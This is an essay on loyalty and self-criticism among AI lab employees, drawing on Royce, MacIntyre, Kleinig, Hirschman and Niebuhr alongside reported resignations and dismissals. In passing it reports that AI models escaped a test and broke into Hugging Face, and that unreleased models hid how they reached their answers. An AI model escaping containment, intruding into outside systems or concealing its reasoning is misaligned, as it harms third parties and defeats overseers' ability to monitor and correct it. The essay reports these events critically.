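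Zarkesh thinks that moment is close. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and give rivals a good idea of how fast a laboratory is improving. He considers this an act of good faith, because OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same, but adds that the company may also expect a rule based on this measure to favour it. Every possible rule has flaws, so staff at a company that a rule would disadvantage will always find respectable reasons to oppose it. People would show a wider loyalty by supporting a reasonable rule even though their own laboratory would fall behind under it.

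### Researchers who left

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after only four months and accused both it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he did not stand to gain from a change in its value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but since he attacked that company too, the stake gives no obvious selfish reason for what he said.

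Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish newspaper report that translates his posts at length, includes his explanation of why people keep building something they fear. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the danger. People at Anthropic, in his view, understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. He considered this an arrogant gamble for a private company, and thought staff who accepted it needed extraordinary confidence that no better course existed.

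Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He worried about what competitive pressure would do later, and described an atmosphere of "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help justify pressing on. He and Zarkesh describe the same weakness in the argument, though they worked at the same company and may have influenced each other.

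After Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that he had only said in public "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a report from the New York Times. These employees were still critical, but they had been discussing the danger among themselves and going back to work, like the silent employees in the whistleblowing studies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that other researchers had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at the company, including Hubinger, publicly endorsed the warning.

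That week, staff at several laboratories pressed their executives for a pause. Altman told an employee meeting that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and on the Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon's resignation was not the only cause. Employees had been alarmed since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But executives had reasons to hesitate. Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public, and both worried that agreeing with competitors to slow down might break antitrust law.

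People also resign for a mixture of reasons. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, complains that Sharma gave almost no specifics and says such letters sometimes advertise the writer's next start-up. Sharma said he hoped to study poetry, which is not lucrative, but his letter gives outsiders little basis for judging the company.

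Resignations are good evidence that some individuals care more about humanity than about their laboratory. They are weaker evidence about the laboratory itself, and may make it worse, because the people who remain are those who can live with its conduct, as at a bank with dishonest sales targets. Hubinger avoids this by staying and speaking out, but Anthropic still benefits from his skill, and an outsider can't easily tell whether he influences the company more than it influences him.

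### Three dismissals

Researchers who stay at their laboratory also face risks. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives. But they thought the mission required employees to work closely with people outside the company, and they feared that their dismissal would frighten former colleagues out of doing so.

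Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says OpenAI told him, without giving details, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people can catch the systems misbehaving. He said publicly that OpenAI had fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. All three denied leaking information to the press.

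OpenAI's research leaders gave a different account the next day. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes their statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns and was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. They did not publish the evidence.

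Without it, an outsider can't decide who is right. Safety researchers can mishandle secrets like anybody else, and an employer may have good reason to dismiss those who do. But the dispute shows how cooperation with outsiders can look like disloyalty from inside a company, much as critics looked like traitors in the nations Niebuhr described. A laboratory has the added difficulty that a researcher who warns outsiders about its technology may give them some of the same information as one who leaks its secrets.

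The three ended by urging their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to its mission and reminding them that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Employees had posted the same slogan in November 2023 when they wanted Altman back, but the dismissed researchers used it to say that staff should make the company keep its promises.

Anonymous criticism continued. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a report by Axios, based on more than two dozen sources, that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers and that staff at both companies feared their leaders would put profit before safety. Some thought new training should stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". Anthropic had by then sold shares to the public, so employees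 who said its products were dangerous could lower the value of their own holdings. That makes the warnings more credible, though anonymity protected the sources from most other consequences of speaking out.

### Loyalty to colleagues at other laboratories

Some employees have tried to organise across companies. In September 2026 Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use the influence this gave them.

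Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a way for researchers to put a wider loyalty above their laboratory. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning people can no longer follow, because they fear that Anthropic will build one first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask organised staff at Anthropic whether they would also refuse to work on such a model. If both groups refused, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. The staff would have the same power that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. The essay also argues that agreements between workers attract less attention from antitrust authorities than agreements between companies, but admits that this example may be on the edge of what the law allows.

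Such a pact would give people a way to act for outsiders other than through their own company, but a narrow one. Staff at Meta or at the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the model, and highly paid researchers might come to use their joint power for themselves, as any group might. The pact would also work only if researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic trusted each other to keep their word. Zarkesh and Coxon both found little such trust at Anthropic.

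## Can a loyal member stay critical?

Most of the researchers who openly criticised their laboratories had already left them, though a few, such as Evan Hubinger, spoke out and stayed. Staying is part of critical loyalty, an attachment to a group that leaves its members free to judge and oppose what it does. Niebuhr wrote in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that critical loyalty is "not impossible" but "not easily achieved", and he did not explain there how anyone achieves it.

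To criticise a group, a member needs a standard that the group can fail to meet. If he learned the standard from the group, he may share its blind spots. If he got it from somewhere else, it isn't obvious why he should stay loyal when the group falls short.

### Loyalty to other people's loyalty

The American philosopher Josiah Royce (1855–1916) thought people could find the standard in loyalty itself. His model in *The Philosophy of Loyalty* (1908) was the Speaker of the House of Commons in January 1642. King Charles I came to the House with soldiers to arrest opposition leaders and asked the Speaker whether he saw them. The Speaker knelt and replied that he had "neither eyes to see nor tongue to speak" except as the House commanded.

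The Speaker was brave, but a man with no eyes or tongue of his own sounds like the uncritical citizen who worried Niebuhr. Royce knew that pirates and feuding families could be just as loyal, and he thought loyalty was good for them too, whatever it did to other people. His safeguard was that people should choose and serve their causes so that there is more loyalty in the world, a rule he called being loyal to loyalty. He argued that since loyalty is the best thing in a person's life, the worst harm in a feud is that each side may destroy the other's chance to be loyal to anything. He called a cause "predatory", and therefore evil, if it depends on overthrowing other people's loyalties.

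Royce agreed with Niebuhr that nobody can be devoted to an abstraction. He thought people should serve universal loyalty through their own families, professions and countries, and that they did so whenever they carried out an ordinary duty. An honest act, for example, helps people trust one another. When Royce was young, he had a friend who could have had a successful scholarly career if he had helped his chief deceive the public about a matter of fact. The friend told the truth and ended up in obscurity. By the same standard, the Volkswagen engineers failed, however much they did for their employer, because they made emissions tests harder to trust.

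Royce's rule is less effective against someone who sincerely believes his group's cause is everyone's cause. Lloyd George could have said that British power kept the peace in which other nations' loyalties flourished. A missionary who persuades a village to abandon its temple believes he has given the villagers something better to be loyal to, not destroyed their loyalty. Royce said he would oppose nobody's loyalty, only "men's blindness in their loyalty", but such a believer tends to think that anyone who resists him is blind.

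A loyal member can test whether his cause is really everyone's by asking how he regards his rivals. If it is, he should be pleased when a competitor serves it well. Shaya Zarkesh complained that Anthropic's staff had a reason to keep thinking badly of other laboratories. Royce's rule would have required them to start by assuming that researchers at OpenAI might be as devoted to humanity as they were.

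The rule also measures harm in an odd way. Royce counted the loss of property, health and life among the evils of a feud, but he considered the loss of loyalty worse. A dam that ruined the fields downstream would seem surprisingly acceptable under the rule if it made the people there more fiercely loyal to one another.

The German-born social thinker Eugen Rosenstock-Huessy objected that loyalty ties people to the past and "can never justify a decisive break", according to First Things' *The limits of loyalty*. Royce's friend did break with his chief, though Royce would have said he was being loyal to the truth. But Royce also expected people to add new loyalties without giving up old ones, which is poor advice for an employee whose company has become dishonest.

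### What a patriot cannot question

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre doubted that people could find a standard outside their own community so easily. In his University of Kansas lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, MacIntyre (1984) described two moralities and declined to choose between them. The one he called liberal requires people to judge as any rational person would, wherever they were born. On this view, patriotism is a vice unless it always gives way to impartial rules.

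The other morality makes patriotism a central virtue. People learn right and wrong only in the form their own community gives them. The rules are justified by the good of the life they make possible there. People also find it hard to behave well without neighbours who expect it of them. If all this is true, someone who detaches himself from his community to judge it will tend to lose the standards he needs to do so.

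MacIntyre accepted that such a patriot must permanently exempt from criticism the nation "conceived as a project", a community that came out of a particular past and that its members have a responsibility to continue. The patriot can still criticize the government, its leaders and its policies. MacIntyre's example was Adam von Trott, who plotted against his government because he was a German patriot. The Nazis executed him after the attempt on Hitler's life in 1944.

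Trott's case also shows the harm the exemption can do. He chose to work inside Germany for Hitler's removal because he wanted to save the country founded in 1871 from being destroyed in defeat. This meant appearing to support the regime, which strengthened it. MacIntyre conceded that patriotism can require people to support a national enterprise that is bad for mankind, and that critics are right to call it "a permanent source of moral danger". He thought liberal morality was dangerous too, because a country needs soldiers whose willingness to fight does not depend on their own judgment of the war.

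MacIntyre offers a better test than Royce for a member who thinks his group's cause is everyone's. In the First World War, the sociologist Max Weber supported Germany as the champion of culture, and his French counterpart Émile Durkheim supported France as the champion of civilisation. MacIntyre did not count this as patriotism, because an ideal gives people of any nationality the same reason to support the country that champions it. So the member should ask whether he would change sides if another group served the ideal better. If he would, he is loyal to the ideal; otherwise he is a patriot, and the ideal explains less of his loyalty than he thought.

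Many people never ask, because they treat their country's cause and the cause of morality as the same. Robespierre proclaimed that the cause of France was the cause of the Rights of Man, and MacIntyre thought many Americans had come to see their own country this way. He expected only confusion from this, since a person cannot consistently put his own country first and treat everyone alike.

MacIntyre's defence of patriotism is hard to extend to employers. He said patriotism would be irrational towards a community held together only by mutual self-interest, and many companies are fairly close to that. Most employees also learned right and wrong long before they were hired. A company's purpose may still inspire its staff, but that gives them a reason to criticise the company when it abandons the purpose, not to exempt it from criticism.

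### Loyal opposition

In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Loyalty*, John Kleinig defines loyalty as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for its own sake, even when persisting is burdensome. He denies that loyalty makes an unconditional claim on anyone. Someone can persist without agreeing, as the idea of a loyal opposition implies. Kleinig argues that where loyalty is a virtue, both the member and the group must be open to corrective criticism. A nurse who tells her hospital's managers that their infection records are false may do more for the hospital than colleagues who say nothing.

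He adds that a loyal critic stays within limits compatible with the good of the group, so she usually won't call for a revolution. If reform fails, the group may forfeit her loyalty, and then she may leave or take stronger action. People can reasonably disagree about when a group has forfeited loyalty. One woman treats her husband's infidelity as damage the couple can repair, while another treats it as the end of the marriage.

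Kleinig says employees should take their complaints outside the organisation only as a last resort, when the wrongdoing is serious and their reasons are strong enough to defend in public. They should also consider whether doing so is likely to change anything.

Other philosophers think that loyalty and good judgement conflict by nature. Ashley Purdy (2025) argues that a loyal person acts as soon as she sees that something would help the object of her loyalty, and resists reconsidering even when she can see that helping is unwise. Kleinig replies that this describes loyalty gone wrong. A loyal person acts quickly because she trusts her friend, and that trust normally rests on an earlier judgement that the friend deserves it. Someone who would help a friend move house without asking why may still want an explanation if asked to help move a body. Kleinig seems right that loyalty can work like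 this, but Purdy's account better fits the wartime citizens Niebuhr described.

It is harder to say how Kleinig's loyal critic can speak for outsiders. A villager who says that the dam will leak is thinking of his village, but one who says that it takes water from the people downstream is thinking of them. Kleinig can count the second villager as a loyal critic if treating outsiders fairly is part of what is good for the village. The villager may well think it is, because loyal members, as Kleinig points out, usually assume that the group shares their basic values, and finding out otherwise is a reason to protest or leave. The critic then judges the group by his own values. This works if he has values that the group did not give him, which MacIntyre doubted.

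### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined when criticism works. He observed that people unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). In Nigeria, he had noticed that the state railway remained bad even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most.

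Loyalty can keep demanding members in an organisation long enough to complain, because it delays their leaving. It can also make their complaints more effective. Managers may pay little attention when someone who never cared about the organisation threatens to leave, but they have reason to worry when a devoted member does. The threat works only if the member can leave, so loyalty is most useful when leaving is possible but painful.

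In Hirschman's account, loyal members hesitate to leave an organisation because they would be giving up the group. Loyalty had the opposite effect in the letter from OpenAI's staff in November 2023. The signers threatened to leave their employer but stay together at Microsoft, so their loyalty to one another made leaving easier and the threat more believable. They would have left behind the nonprofit board, the part of OpenAI meant to put humanity ahead of the company. They exercised voice very effectively, and the board lost. But Hirschman's theory doesn't settle whether the signers were correcting an organisation in decline or removing its means of correcting itself, because the answer depends on whether OpenAI was essentially its people or its mission.

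Loyalty can also keep people in an organisation too long. Hirschman discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections everyone could predict and then discount. Each of them could tell himself that the policy would be worse without him, and the worse the policy became, the more convincing that sounded. A worried researcher at an AI company can reason the same way.

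In Hirschman's theory, members judge an organisation mainly by how well it serves them, so the theory is a poor guide to organisations that serve their members at other people's expense. Villagers, for example, are unlikely to complain about a dam that waters their own fields, even if it harms people elsewhere.

### In the battle and above it

Niebuhr gave an answer during the Second World War. Before the United States entered the war, he argued with Christians who wanted to stay out of it. Afterwards he worried more about American self-righteousness. Erwin's *The Theological Vision of Reinhold Niebuhr's The Irony of American History* identifies his clearest statement as a short article of autumn 1942, in which he urged Christians to be "in the battle and above it". Being in the battle meant defending a cause, a nation or justice against its enemies. Being above it meant understanding "how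 imperfect the cause is which we defend", admitting the sins of one's own nation, and recognising a common humanity with even the worst enemy.

Loyalty and self-criticism usually interfere with each other. People who dwell on their country's faults tend to become less willing to fight for it, while those who fight hardest often need to believe that the enemy is wicked and they are not. Niebuhr's model was Abraham Lincoln, who condemned slavery and fought the American Civil War until the North won, but in 1865 asked his own side to act "with malice toward none" and reminded them that the South prayed to the same God. Niebuhr thought Lincoln had found a way between inaction and fanaticism that many theologians in both men's times had missed. He kept returning to a president who had died more than seventy years earlier, which suggests he thought few people combined loyalty with self-criticism.

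Niebuhr tried to be both loyal and critical. When many Americans blamed all Germans for the war, he chaired a group that supported Germans who resisted Hitler. He had found one of them, the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a teaching post in New York, but Bonhoeffer gave it up after 26 days to go home. Bonhoeffer wrote to Niebuhr that he would have no right to help rebuild Christian life in Germany after the war if he did not share his people's trials. The Nazis executed him in 1945 for his part in a plot against Hitler. After the war, Niebuhr also criticised the cause he had defended. Gaston describes his 1947 complaint about Americans' devotion to democracy.

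Erwin points out that Niebuhr's article did not explain how anyone gets above the battle. Niebuhr gave a religious answer in other writings of the period. He held that God judges every nation and finds none of them righteous, so a believer can be sure that something is wrong with his own side even when he cannot see what it is. He also thought that nobody completely escapes self-centredness, including people whom God's grace has changed. Even a person who sees his country's faults clearly can soon become proud of having seen them, which is why Niebuhr considered critical loyalty so difficult.

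Two of Niebuhr's admirers accepted his politics without his religion. The philosopher Sidney Hook said that none of Niebuhr's political positions depended on his theology, and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that he reached much the same positions without it. An atheist can support a just war and admit his own side's faults, but it is less clear what he would put in God's place as a judge of his nation, because democracy and civilisation are the ideals that nations most often claim to represent. Belief in God helps only if the believer expects God to criticise him as well, and Niebuhr himself complained that the nations at war were all confident of God's favour.

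Humility may also change very little. In 1943 Niebuhr defended the Allied bombing of German cities, arguing that a nation could not give up such a weapon without surrendering to an enemy who kept it, but that people could use it without hatred or self-righteousness. That attitude may have been good for the Allies' souls and for the peace that followed, but it made no difference to the families being bombed. But in 1942 he had objected when the American government forced Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast. The difference between accepting a policy humbly and opposing it matters for judging whether someone's loyalty is critical, because admitting a group's faults does not help outsiders if the member never refuses the group anything.

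### Where does the critic stand?

Suppose the villager who thought the dam did little harm now learns that each day's work costs the people downstream 20. Royce would have him ask what the dam does to the other village, whose members are as attached to it as he is to his own. MacIntyre used a very similar case, in which two communities need the same scarce land. His patriot judges from inside his own village's history. He may denounce the village's leaders, but if the village can't survive without the water, he helps build the dam. Kleinig's loyal critic consults his own values and speaks up at the village meeting. Hirschman advises on how to make the meeting listen, but doesn't address what the villager should say there.

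Niebuhr would ask the villager to recognize that neither village is innocent. His village might still have a just claim to some of the water, as Indians had a just complaint against the British Empire. He could then keep digging, but he would have to stop telling himself that the dam was good for the whole valley, and be ready to refuse if his village took more than its share.

Royce and Niebuhr come closest to judging the group from outside, where harm to outsiders is easiest to see. But both leave the villager to assess that harm himself. He can follow either of them sincerely and still believe that the harm is only 2, because he can't learn from loyalty to loyalty or humility before God how much water the fields downstream have lost. The people who live there know, and he would do better to ask them than to imagine their answer, since he will probably imagine them less upset than they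 are.
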